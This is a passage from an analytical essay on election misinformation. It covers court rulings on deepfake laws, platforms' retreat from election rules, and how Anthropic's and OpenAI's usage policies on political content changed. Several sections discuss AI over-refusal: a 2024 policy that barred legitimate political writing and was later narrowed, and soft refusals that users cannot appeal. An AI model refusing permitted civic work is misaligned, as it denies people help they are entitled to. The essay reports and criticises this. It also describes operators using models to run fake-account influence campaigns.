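Courts have been much less willing to let governments punish falsehoods about candidates. In 2012, the US Supreme Court rejected a general exception for false speech in a case about a man who lied about winning a military medal. *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) concerned an Ohio law against false statements about candidates. An anti-abortion group had planned billboards saying that Congressman Steven Driehaus had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion, based on his vote for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus filed a complaint under the law.

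Whether the billboards were false depended on how one read a long and complicated health insurance statute. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the group to challenge the Ohio law without waiting for a prosecution, but did not decide whether the law was constitutional. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2016. Driehaus's complaint shows why judges distrust such laws. A candidate can use them against an opponent in the middle of a campaign, when even an unsuccessful complaint takes up time and money.

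California passed two laws against election deepfakes in 2024. One of them, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue the person who distributed it. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, challenged both laws. He had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a video he labelled as parody, in which she calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom had publicly condemned the video.

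In August 2025, the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down California's AB 2839. Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and mentioned the New Hampshire robocalls, but he found that the law went much too far. It covered fakes that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, but not equally false ones that were flattering, and the harm only had to be "reasonably likely". Satirists could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, but the judge thought this would ruin the joke, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account of the case by Kohls's lawyers. They also say that the state couldn't say whether Kohls's own video was illegal.

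The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down earlier the same month. He did so for a different reason, which was that a federal law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed in March, addresses only AB 2655.

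Hawaii lost a similar case on 30 January 2026. Its law banned recklessly distributing deceptive AI-made advertisements that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the judge's objection that the law forced speakers to assess this risk themselves, without clear and objective standards. She also thought officials might enforce the law against views they disliked.

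Other deepfake laws are still in force. More than half of US states have one, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen (cited in The Washington Times, 2026). In February, a federal appeals court refused to block Minnesota's ban because a state legislator had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). X Corp. had also failed to get an early ruling against the ban because it had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). Neither decision establishes that the ban is constitutional.

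### The line that US courts leave open

Mendez suggested that California could instead target demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told Ars Technica reporter Belanger that the Supreme Court has also suggested that governments could regulate disinformation about the mechanics of voting. In a 2018 case about what people may wear at polling places, the Court wrote that it did not doubt that states could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

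According to the Brennan Center, Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia already have laws of this kind, and the challengers in Hawaii pointed out that the state already prohibits knowingly publishing false information about when, where and how to vote. A state could therefore probably punish someone who deliberately sent the Wednesday text. It would have much more trouble punishing the selective advertisement, the disputed allegation or a single letter from an invented nurse, unless the text was also defamatory or fraudulent.

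The First Amendment restricts governments, so AI developers are free to refuse requests for speech that a state can't ban. A model's refusal to write the nurse's letter also carries no criminal penalty. But the objections to the California and Hawaii laws also apply to a developer's rules. If a satirist can't tell what puts a candidate's prospects at risk, a model probably can't apply that standard consistently. And a rule that bans deceptive attacks but allows deceptive praise would favor politicians with more to hide.

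Brazil's rule is much broader. In 2024 its electoral court banned deepfakes used to harm or favour a candidate. The ban covers synthetic audio and video that creates or alters the voice or image of a living, dead or fictional person, even with that person's permission. A candidate who breaks the rule can lose the right to stand or, if elected, lose office.

The ban avoids the one-sidedness that Mendez criticised in California's law, because it treats flattering fakes like hostile ones. It could also cover a campaign video of an invented nurse, but not a written letter from her. A model could apply the ban fairly easily, since it depends on the recording's content, not the user's intent. But it also covers uses that deceive nobody, such as a candidate openly cloning her own voice. It would be too broad as a rule for models in countries without such a law.

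### Cartoons as an alternative to refusal

OpenAI has tried to deal with deceptive images without judging each user's intentions. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has followed a rule to draw images of election interference, and images that may discourage voting, as cartoons. OpenAI reasons that people are less likely to mistake a cartoon for documentary evidence, and it wants to leave room for illustration and social commentary.

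This is a sensible compromise for a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box. A realistic version is harmful because it looks like a news photograph. A cartoonist can still make her point about fraud without adding a disclaimer like the one California demanded of Kohls. The compromise is less useful to a teacher who wants realistic fakes for a lesson, but it still helps her more than an outright refusal would.

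The method fails when the false claim is in an image's text. Mackey's images were fake advertisements telling people to vote by text, and a cartoon with the same instruction would be about as misleading. OpenAI partly addresses this by applying its ban on election interference to cartoons as well, but the model or the company still has to recognise that the instruction is false.

Readers can tell that a cartoon isn't real, but written text has no equivalent format. If a model exaggerated a fictional nurse's letter until nobody took it for real, the letter would be useless to a novelist, and a propagandist could ask for a more believable draft. A note saying that the nurse is fictional would protect readers only until someone deleted it.

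### How much harm the writing adds

A false message harms nobody until voters see it. Mackey's case shows unusually concretely how far a deceptive message can get without AI. About 5,000 people texted the number in the images. The Clinton campaign had already noticed the scheme, and about 98% of the people who texted got an automatic reply saying that the advertisement didn't come from the campaign. Roughly 100 people got no warning, and some of them may have texted out of curiosity. Prosecutors presented no evidence that his posts had kept anyone from voting.

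Reviews of the 2024 elections found less harm from AI than many people had predicted. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute counted only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content during that year's British, French and European Union elections, and found no evidence that they changed the results.

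These findings are good evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections, but they don't show that AI had no effect. Researchers can count viral public posts more easily than private messages. A message giving the wrong voting date could also cause people in one neighbourhood to miss the vote, even if it never went viral.

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how much an influence campaign can depend on distribution. In December, the constitutional court annulled the first round after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. The reports emphasised networks of accounts and paid influencers, without which better text or video would have been of little use.

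Later evidence gives more reason for concern, though mostly about how much propaganda AI can help produce. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda website with links to Russia that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study does not show that the site changed any votes.

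Convincing fakes don't always work. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake of a television news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. The video combined a false claim about the election with invented footage of real journalists. Connolly condemned it, social media companies removed copies, and she won with 63% of the vote. She was so far ahead that her victory is weak evidence of how a similar video might affect a close race.

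The Iranian operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 is more worrying, because real news outlets published some of its stories and the operatives didn't have to build their own audience. Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns suggest that models can now do some of the work of running fake accounts, although a simulated platform can't show how real voters would react.

The value of refusing depends on the request. Anyone can write a text falsely telling voters that the election has moved to Wednesday in a few seconds, so a model that refuses does very little to stop a determined liar. The best argument for refusing is that someone who asks for a real date-change hoax to send to voters has no legitimate need for it. A propagandist also has little need of a model to write a single letter from an invented nurse.

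The Brennan Center notes that earlier foreign influence operations often gave themselves away by repeating the same text and making translation mistakes. A language model can write three hundred letters from invented nurses in fluent English and give each nurse a different life story. Writing that many different letters used to take much more work, so this is probably where a model's ability to generate text adds the most harm.

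## How social media platforms drew the line and then moved it

Social media is an obvious place to post letters from invented nurses, and the large platforms have years of experience deciding which election posts to remove. In 2020, several of them adopted strict rules against false claims about election results, but by the end of 2025 they had dropped most of those rules. Their rules against false voting instructions and fake accounts have lasted much better.

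### Twitter before and after it became X

Twitter's civic integrity policy at first dealt with the most direct harms, such as false voting instructions. Twitter (2020) then announced a broader version, which took effect on 17 September 2020, less than seven weeks before the US presidential election. Under this version, Twitter would also label or remove false or misleading information "intended to undermine public confidence in an election". According to ITPro's *Twitter expands civic integrity policy ahead of US election*, this included posts encouraging unlawful tactics to prevent a peaceful transfer of power. Followers could still see the labelled posts, but Twitter no longer amplified them.

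The episode that most discredited Twitter's moderation involved a different rule, its ban on distributing hacked material. On 14 October 2020 the New York Post published a story based on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter cited the ban when it blocked links to the story and locked the newspaper's account. It had not found the story false, and nobody had shown that the emails were hacked. Within two days Twitter narrowed the ban to material posted by hackers or people working with them, and on 30 October it unlocked the account. Facebook had limited the story's spread while it waited for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs its parent company Meta, said in 2024 that this had been a mistake. News organisations later authenticated many of the emails.

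Three weeks before an election, Twitter guessed wrongly about where some documents came from. Critics often cite this, less precisely, as a case of a disinformation rule suppressing the truth. YouTube also had a rule about hacked material, which EU DisinfoLab (2023) listed in a June comparison of platforms, but the rule no longer appears in YouTube's election policy.

In January 2022, Twitter told CNN that in March 2021 it had stopped enforcing its policy against claims about the 2020 election because the election was over. Elon Musk, who bought the company in October 2022 and later renamed it X, narrowed the written policy. In August 2023, X announced that it would concentrate on content that could intimidate or deceive people into giving up their right to take part, without "censoring political debate".

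The current version, X's *Civic Integrity* (2025), covers false information about how to vote, false claims that discourage voting, and intimidation. The bigger change that November was in enforcement. Sifaoui (2025), in *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy*, notes that X had previously said it would label violating posts and restrict their reach. It now reserves that label for "critical escalations" and relies mainly on Community Notes, which are short corrections that volunteers write and rate. When a user reports a post under the policy, X turns the report into a request for a note. The text that falsely says the vote has moved to Wednesday (H) clearly breaks X's rules, but reporting it may only lead X to ask volunteers for a note.

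### YouTube's retreat in two stages

In December 2020, after the states' deadline for certifying their results had passed, YouTube began removing videos that falsely claimed widespread fraud had changed the result of the US presidential election. It ended the ban on 2 June 2023, after removing tens of thousands of videos. In *An update on our approach to US election misinformation*, the company said that removals curbed some misinformation but could also curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence.

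An older version of YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* shows that after June 2023 the ban still applied to the 2021 German election and three Brazilian presidential elections. YouTube therefore prohibited videos saying that fraud had decided Brazil's 2018 election but allowed the same claim about the 2020 US election. The risk of violence does not clearly explain the difference, because rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 and Brazilian government buildings in January 2023. *YouTube allows claims of fraud in Brazilian elections* (Duong, 2025) reports that the last of these bans ended on 28 August 2025.

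On 23 September 2025, lawyers for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee in a letter that creators banned under YouTube's old rules on elections and Covid-19 could apply to return. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reports that the lawyers presented this as a commitment to free expression "no matter the political atmosphere".

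### Meta's fact-checkers and its rules for advertisements

Meta launched its fact-checking programme in 2016, after criticism of Facebook's effect on that year's election. Independent organisations rated popular posts, and Meta labelled the ones they found false and showed them to fewer people. Zuckerberg announced on 7 January 2025 that the programme would end in the United States, and it closed there that April, but it continues in many other countries. In March 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reported that the Board had agreed to advise Meta on how to extend Community Notes beyond the United States.

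Meta's notes work much like X's. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful (Meta, 2026). Users can also add notes to politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking.

Meta changed its advertising rules earlier and with less publicity. Its policy had barred advertisements that "delegitimized an election", according to Gizmodo, but in August 2022 Meta narrowed this to an "upcoming or ongoing election". Advertisers could then pay to tell people that the 2020 election had been stolen. Few people noticed the change until the Wall Street Journal reported it in November 2023. Meta replied that it had announced its approach openly. Good Morning America quotes the sentence Meta relied on, which promised to reject advertisements questioning "the legitimacy of the upcoming election". That sentence didn't mention past elections, so readers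 had to infer that advertisements could question those.

GigaLaw's *Meta to Allow Political Ads Questioning Legitimacy of 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that executives considered free speech and earlier US elections whose results some voters might have contested. Their concern is fair, since a rule against questioning any result would also have covered accurate complaints. Some Meta employees objected that people use claims about 2020 to justify harassing election workers and changing how future elections run, an argument Tech Policy Press developed. An advertisement saying that voting machines stole the last election is also a warning about the next one if the county still uses the machines.

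### Why the companies dropped the rules

The companies say they changed their rules because the rules caused too many mistakes, and some evidence supports this. In March 2022, YouTube suspended the news outlet The Hill for a week after one of its programmes showed clips of Donald Trump that included his false claims about the 2020 election. Reason's *YouTube Abandons Election Misinformation Policy That Censored Political Speech* treats YouTube's reversal as a tacit admission that the crackdown had harmed political expression. But YouTube published no error rate, and when Axios asked how it had reached its conclusion, a spokesperson referred it to the announcement (*Scoop*, 2023).

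In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes. That is a good reason to fix the systems that removed posts, but not to end fact-checking, because the fact-checkers could not remove anything.

Another argument is that a private company shouldn't decide what is true. X said in 2023 that it "shouldn't determine the truthfulness of disputed information". Meta's *Misinformation* argues more carefully that the company can list what it forbids in violent images, but that simply banning misinformation would give users no useful notice, since facts change and Meta doesn't have perfect access to them. This is persuasive about misinformation in general, but less so about the 2020 result, which more than 60 lawsuits had tested by the time Meta changed its advertising rules. Both companies also still decide what is true when a post gives a voting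 date.

Conservatives also say that moderators were biased against them. Zuckerberg made a similar claim when he called the fact-checkers too politically biased. However, OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking as Silicon Valley prepares for Trump* (2025) cites research showing that Republicans circulated more unfounded claims, so even an unbiased checker would have flagged more Republican posts. It adds that researchers lack the data to determine whether a whole platform is biased.

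### Government pressure from both parties

Republicans argue that the Biden administration forced the platforms to suppress speech. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued over this, citing restrictions on posts about Covid-19 and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided on 26 June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against them. The majority found that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own judgement, had probably caused the restrictions on their posts, or would cause more. Platforms had moderated similar content before the officials got involved. The three dissenters thought the officials had coerced Facebook. The majority decided only that these plaintiffs could not sue, and did not decide whether the administration had forced platforms to suppress speech.

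In its September 2025 letter, Alphabet revived the accusation by stating that senior Biden officials had "pressed" the company about users' Covid-19 content. Raskin (2025), the Judiciary Committee's senior Democrat, replied that 20 Alphabet employees had given evidence to the committee and none had described coercion. Both accounts could be true, because officials can press a company hard without threatening it. Raskin also pointed out that YouTube agreed within days of the letter to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended account. Meta had settled a similar suit for $25 million that January.

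The evidence that Trump influenced Meta is better. As Bernard recalls, Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with jail after Zuckerberg and his wife gave money to help run the 2020 election. Zuckerberg called the 2024 election a "cultural tipping point" when he ended fact-checking (Shalvey, 2025, *Facebook, Instagram dump fact-checkers, citing election as 'cultural tipping point'*). Trump said "Probably" when a reporter asked him whether Meta was responding to his threats.

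The timing of these changes is hard to explain by pressure from any one president. Twitter broadened its policy in September 2020 and YouTube introduced its ban that December, so neither can have been obeying the Biden administration, which took office in January 2021. Meta relaxed its advertising rule and YouTube ended its US ban while Biden was president. Republican politicians could still put pressure on companies then, particularly after they took control of the House in January 2023, but Trump could not threaten companies with government action. Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking two weeks before his second inauguration, which fits the political explanation much better.

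Money probably mattered as well, though the companies rarely mention it. Meta paid its fact-checkers, whereas volunteers write community notes. In August 2023, X announced that it was expanding its safety and elections teams, but Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* records that X cut half of its election integrity team the following month.

### Whether labels, removals and notes worked

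The loss of these rules matters more because they had some effect. Twitter reported that it labelled about 300,000 posts in the two weeks around the 2020 election, roughly 0.2% of all posts about the election. It estimated that people shared labelled posts with a comment of their own 29% less often, partly because they saw a warning before sharing. Sanderson and colleagues (2021) found that Trump's posts from that period spread further when they had a warning label than when they didn't. Twitter was more likely to label posts that were going to spread anyway, so this doesn't show that the labels made them spread further.

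When Twitter went further and stopped people from sharing one of Trump's posts, the post spread less on Twitter. But Sanderson and colleagues found that the same messages then appeared more often on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit than Trump's other messages did. Removing accounts seems to have had a larger effect. Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the Capitol, and McCabe and colleagues (2024) found that the circulation of misinformation on the platform fell sharply. They could not fully separate the effect of the suspensions from the effect of the election dispute ending.

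X reports that people who read a community note are on average 30% less likely to agree with the substance of the post. In a letter to Zuckerberg, nineteen members of Congress objected that notes "do not stop the spread" of a false post (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). They are right that a note doesn't make the platform show the post to fewer people, but users may share the post less. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts on X fell by almost half after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

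Many false posts never get a note. The Center for Countering Digital Hate looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes, and X had not shown the notes to ordinary users on 209 of them. Requiring agreement among people who usually disagree protects against one-sided notes, but it also makes a note least likely to appear on a claim that divides people by party. The system should work better for a wrong polling date, though a note that takes two days to appear is little use if the hoax went out the day before the vote.

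Rules also fail when platforms enforce them poorly. TikTok has banned political advertisements since 2019, yet it did worst at catching false election advertisements when the campaign group Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted them to three platforms, according to Fortune (2022). In another test two years later, TikTok approved four advertisements that it should have rejected. In *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation* (Ortutay, 2024), a TikTok spokesman said that this was only the first stage of moderation and that the advertisements never ran.

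### Which rules lasted

The current policies mostly support a simple hypothesis. Bans on false voting procedures, impersonation and coordinated fake accounts survived, while bans on claims about who really won did not:

| What the rule forbids | X | YouTube | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information about how to vote | Kept, but rarely more than a note | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Deceptive impersonation and fake accounts | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
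| False claims that a past election was stolen | Dropped | Dropped between 2023 and 2025 | Dropped for advertisements in 2022 | Kept for advertisements |

In the statement by Richardson in September 2026, Google confirmed that YouTube still prohibits content that misleads people about how, when and where to vote. Meta removes false claims about voting dates and methods, about whether a vote will count and about whether a candidate is running. Its rule on immigration officers is stricter and covers "false or unverified" claims that they are at a polling place. Meta also reports removing 200 networks of coordinated fake accounts since 2017.

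TikTok is the clearest counterexample. Its *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) banned misinformation about the "final results or outcome of an election", and its advertising policy still had the same ban in August 2026. TikTok's US service changed hands in January 2026 without a retreat like Twitter's. In TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), the new operator said the Community Guidelines had not changed since its previous filing.

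Another exception is Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, which still forbids advertisers in the United States, Brazil, India, Israel, Mexico and Britain from questioning the legitimacy of an upcoming or ongoing election or claiming victory too early. Meta also still bans ads containing claims that fact-checkers have debunked, although it no longer pays anyone to check claims in the United States. YouTube still removes false claims that a candidate or sitting official is too young for office, isn't a citizen or has died. Such claims can be as partisan as claims about fraud, as the long campaign over Barack Obama's birthplace showed.

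The rules on voting procedures changed slightly. YouTube's older examples of voter suppression included false claims that noncitizen voting had decided past elections and that hackers had altered votes on Brazilian machines. The current policy omits both. YouTube says its list is incomplete, so it could still remove such videos, but it no longer warns creators that it might.

The pattern has more to do with whether an election is upcoming or past than with how easily companies can check a claim. Ease of checking explains why they kept the rule about candidates' ages, but not why they dropped their rules on the 2020 election, whose result was about as well established as any political fact can be. A false voting date can make someone miss next week's vote, whereas a false claim about a past result does its harm indirectly, by making people distrust the next one. Meta's advertising rule draws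 exactly this line between upcoming and past elections.

Politics also helps explain which rules survived. Donald Trump, the leader of one of America's two main parties, insisted that he had won in 2020, so rules against that claim faced political opposition that rules against publishing wrong voting dates did not. Whether a rule survived is therefore only weak evidence of whether it was good. Still, a company that adopts a rule it can't sustain may end up worse off than if it had never had one, because it then has to explain why it now allows a claim it once removed as dangerous.

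### Hosting speech and writing it

A platform receives a finished post and can leave it up, label it, limit its reach or remove it, whereas a language model can correct a wrong registration deadline as it writes and tell the user about the change. The user loses nothing she was entitled to, and she can still type her own version if she disagrees. This favours stricter accuracy rules for models than for platforms, because a correction restricts the speaker much less than a removal does.

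A model also contributes more to what it writes than a platform does to what its users post. A platform that carries a false story about stolen ballots can say that the story is somebody else's, but a developer can't if its model supplied the county, the number of ballots and a quotation from a witness. The developer also can't leave the checking to other users. Community notes depend on strangers seeing a post and disagreeing about it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot normally has one reader, who may be asking because she doesn't know the answer.

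Other differences favour looser rules, particularly about refusing. According to TikTok's filing, its software scans a video before it appears and sends videos with many views to human reviewers. TikTok can also leave a video online but keep it out of the feed that recommends videos to strangers. It can therefore tolerate some doubt at the start and review a video again if it becomes popular. A model has to decide at once, with no view count, whether to help with a draft that the user may never publish. If it refused everything that might do harm if widely shared, it would refuse a lot of text that would never be shared.

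Mistakes are also harder to discover when a language model makes them. YouTube emails people when it removes their videos, and X lets authors appeal against its label. Someone whose chatbot refuses to write a flyer usually has nobody to appeal to, and she may not notice a soft refusal. Journalists could argue about the New York Post's story because they knew Twitter had blocked it. The Oversight Board's study of models required thousands of requests to find out whose critics the models were refusing to help.

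The common argument that models can be lenient because platforms will catch whatever they let through is weaker now than it was in 2020. The letter to Zuckerberg describes "Emily Hart", a conservative American influencer whom a medical student in India had invented with AI tools. Instagram eventually enforced its rule against fake identities and removed the account for fraudulent activity, but by then its posts had millions of views.

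Political pressure has already reached language models. An opinion article in The New Republic describes a policy that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026, under which companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" might be deceiving consumers. A platform criticised for its users' opinions can reply that they are not its own, but a developer can less easily say that about its model's answers. This is a reason to be wary of rules that require a model to judge contested political claims, but not of rules that require it to give the correct election date.

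The letter from the retired nurse (G) shows how the positions of the platform and the model complement each other. TikTok's 2023 rules forbade presenting as a person who does not exist "with a demonstrated intent to mislead", and its moderators could look for that intent in how an account behaved. The letter itself would show them only a plausible nurse. The model has no view of the account, but the user may have told it outright that the nurse is invented. If the user adds that she will send the letter to a newspaper as genuine, the model has more evidence of the deception than any platform that later carries the letter, and its help is much harder to excuse.

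## What AI developers allow and forbid, and how their rules have changed

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic's rules forbade a volunteer from using Claude to write a speech for her candidate (E), even if every word was true. Anthropic has allowed the same request since September 2025. It changed its mind about such speeches, though they were no safer than before. OpenAI and Perplexity each set a different limit.

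Usage policies are the closest thing to a public statement of what each AI developer considers harmful, though a model may well carry out a request that breaks its developer's policy. Someone defending premise (1), that the prompts in the low-refusal studies ask for harmful things, might look to these policies for support.

### Anthropic's rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Three of them show how the company's treatment of elections changed.

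Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, barred people from using Claude to promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". The word "issue" extended the ban well beyond elections. Using Claude to write a leaflet against closing a village library, for example, would have broken it. A separate rule against lobbying covered attempts to influence legislators' decisions, so a constituent who asked Claude to help her urge her representative to vote for a bill probably broke that rule.

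The 2024 text was also ambiguous. It banned false information about election procedures "or discouraging participation in an election", without making clear whether the discouragement had to involve false information. If it didn't, the rule covered sincere calls for a boycott. Later versions cover only discouragement through deception or intimidation.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025) explains why the company narrowed its broad ban on political uses. Anthropic had adopted the ban because nobody knew how AI-written content would affect democracy, but users said it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, the company barred only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved targeting voters.

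Anthropic said the risks were still prominent, but it had decided that its ban was turning away too many legitimate users, which is the usual complaint about over-refusal.

Anthropic announced the current version of its *Usage Policy* (2026) on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across several sections, so it gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns.

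Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* forbids inventing people or news outlets to mislead readers about a message's source or how many people agree with it. It also forbids hiding who sponsors content meant to influence public opinion. Customers may not imitate a real candidate or election office, interfere with voting or counting, spread false information about candidates or procedures, or deceive or frighten people out of voting. The policy allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, an exception it lacked in 2024.

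Another rule forbids planting content on supposedly independent websites to influence search results and chatbot answers. Researchers had looked for this tactic in the study of Kremlin-linked websites.

Most of these rules are easy to defend, but the one on hidden sponsorship is harder because it seems to forbid some of the anonymous leaflets that the US Supreme Court protected in 1995. A woman who prints a leaflet at her own expense and leaves her name off it conceals its sponsor, even though she deceives nobody about anything else. Anthropic probably meant to target front groups and paid influencers, but its wording doesn't distinguish them from someone like her.

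Journalists described the October announcement in opposite ways. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms, while Rijo stressed that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalised targeting. Each is right about part of the change, but the new text took effect nine days after the midterms, so the 2025 rules applied throughout the election.

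Enforcement did become stricter. Anthropic used to act if it learned of a violation, and it can now act if it suspects one. Its penalties, which previously started at slowing down a customer's access, now also include warnings and limits. These changes make it easier to stop someone who has ordered letters from three hundred invented nurses. They also make it easier to penalize an honest party office by mistake for drafting letters for three hundred real members, since the two accounts could look much alike until somebody checks the names.

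According to Rijo, Anthropic also no longer requires customers who automatically generate and publish content to arrange human review and disclose the use of AI. This helps a small news site that covers elections honestly, but removes a check that might have caught a wrong registration deadline.

### Whether Anthropic still restricts voter targeting

The 2025 policy banned "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". No rule in the current policy mentions targeting voters. Several others come close:

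- Customers may not combine personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure without people's agreement. This applies only if the profiles serve some other prohibited use, so a broker whose profiles help a party send honest texts seems to be in the clear.
- Customers may not target or track people without consent by monitoring their online activities, communications or associations, and this includes analysing data that somebody collected earlier. A campaign that gave Claude records of what voters read online might break this rule. But it belongs to a section on surveillance and policing, and Anthropic may not have meant it to cover an ordinary voter file.
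- Customers may not use biometric data to infer people's political opinions, or rate people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent. Campaigns often score voters on how likely they are to turn out. Whether turning out to vote is "social behavior" is anybody's guess.
- Customers may not exploit people because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, or offer products that use manipulative techniques to impair decision-making.

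The last of these is the most relevant to the 500 texts (F). It resembles Rudinow's account of manipulation, which depends on whether a message plays on a weakness. The persuasion experiments also give some support to dropping the broader ban, because personal information added little to a chatbot's effect. However, in 2025 Anthropic had described the activities it prohibited as misleading or invasive. A voter can object to a campaign using a file about her even if the resulting text doesn't persuade her, and the remaining rules only partly address that objection.

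It is also unclear whether the texts must be labeled as AI-written. Anthropic forbids automated messages to voters at scale "that conceal their artificial origin", and a message signed with an invented volunteer's name would clearly do so. The rule is harder to apply if the campaign signs the texts itself and doesn't mention that Claude wrote them. Anthropic explicitly requires chatbots that deal with the public to disclose that they are AI, but it has no equally explicit requirement for one-way texts. A campaign could reasonably conclude that it needs no label, but it couldn't be sure.

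### OpenAI's distinction between speeches and texts

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar "political campaigning" and lobbying outright, along with election interference and demobilisation. Read literally, this would rule out the candidate's speech. But OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning much more narrowly, as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

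Under the narrower definition, a campaign may use ChatGPT to brainstorm slogans, summarise polls, prepare internal memos, and write speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign emails, texts, posts or advertisements at scale, decide which voters should get which message, or run a campaign chatbot for the public. It also may not use ChatGPT to write messages for individuals or segments of the electorate, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". The restrictions apply to everyone, including volunteers with no official role.

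So OpenAI forbids the 500 texts, even if the sender reads every message before it goes out, while Anthropic now mostly allows them. They also differ over chatbots that imitate candidates. In 2024 OpenAI suspended the one that imitated Dean Phillips, and it would have to do the same today. Anthropic would probably allow it, provided the candidate had agreed and the chatbot told voters that it was AI.

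The best argument for treating the speech and the texts differently is again variety, since reporters can attend a speech but may never see most of the texts. Even so, OpenAI's distinction has some strange results. A volunteer may ask ChatGPT for a script and read it to 200 voters over the phone, but she appears to break the rules if she asks for the same words as a text message to those voters.

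OpenAI says it set the limits to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason supports a temporary rule, but it doesn't imply that a text to farmers about farm subsidies wrongs them. OpenAI also doesn't say when society will have adapted or how anyone could tell.

OpenAI used to give a different reason. Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations* quotes a company blog post saying that OpenAI was still trying to understand how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and would not allow applications for political campaigning until it knew more. The experiments described earlier have since provided much of that knowledge, and on the whole they support relaxing the rule. No experiment on persuasion could weaken the newer reason, because private messages are hard for outsiders to monitor however persuasive they are.

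OpenAI has changed its rules on political content before. According to a user's post on its developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, earlier versions prohibited political uses such as fundraising emails. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, then told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that OpenAI was only trying to prevent "scaled use". OpenAI revised the written policy after the newspaper contacted it. Its record of changes includes an even stricter rule from February 2021, which barred customers from building tools that generated tweets.

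The formal policy is therefore broader than the position Malfacini described. Bernard pointed out the mismatch in June 2026, and OpenAI kept the broad wording when it revised the policy that autumn. The words "political campaigning" now carry a link, presumably to the help page, which would clear up the mismatch for anyone who follows it. Neither document explains lobbying, so a constituent who wants help with a letter to her senator can't tell whether she is allowed to ask. Two researchers testing the same model could also label the same speech differently, as harmful if they used only the formal policy or as legitimate if they used the help page.

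Readers also can't infer from the rules how ChatGPT behaves. Mozilla's researchers used an ordinary subscription to generate personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes, and concluded that OpenAI wasn't enforcing its policy. More recently, Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that 39 congressional candidates had declared payments for OpenAI subscriptions. The payments are weaker evidence than Mozilla's test, because the candidates may have used ChatGPT for speeches and memos, which OpenAI invites campaigns to do.

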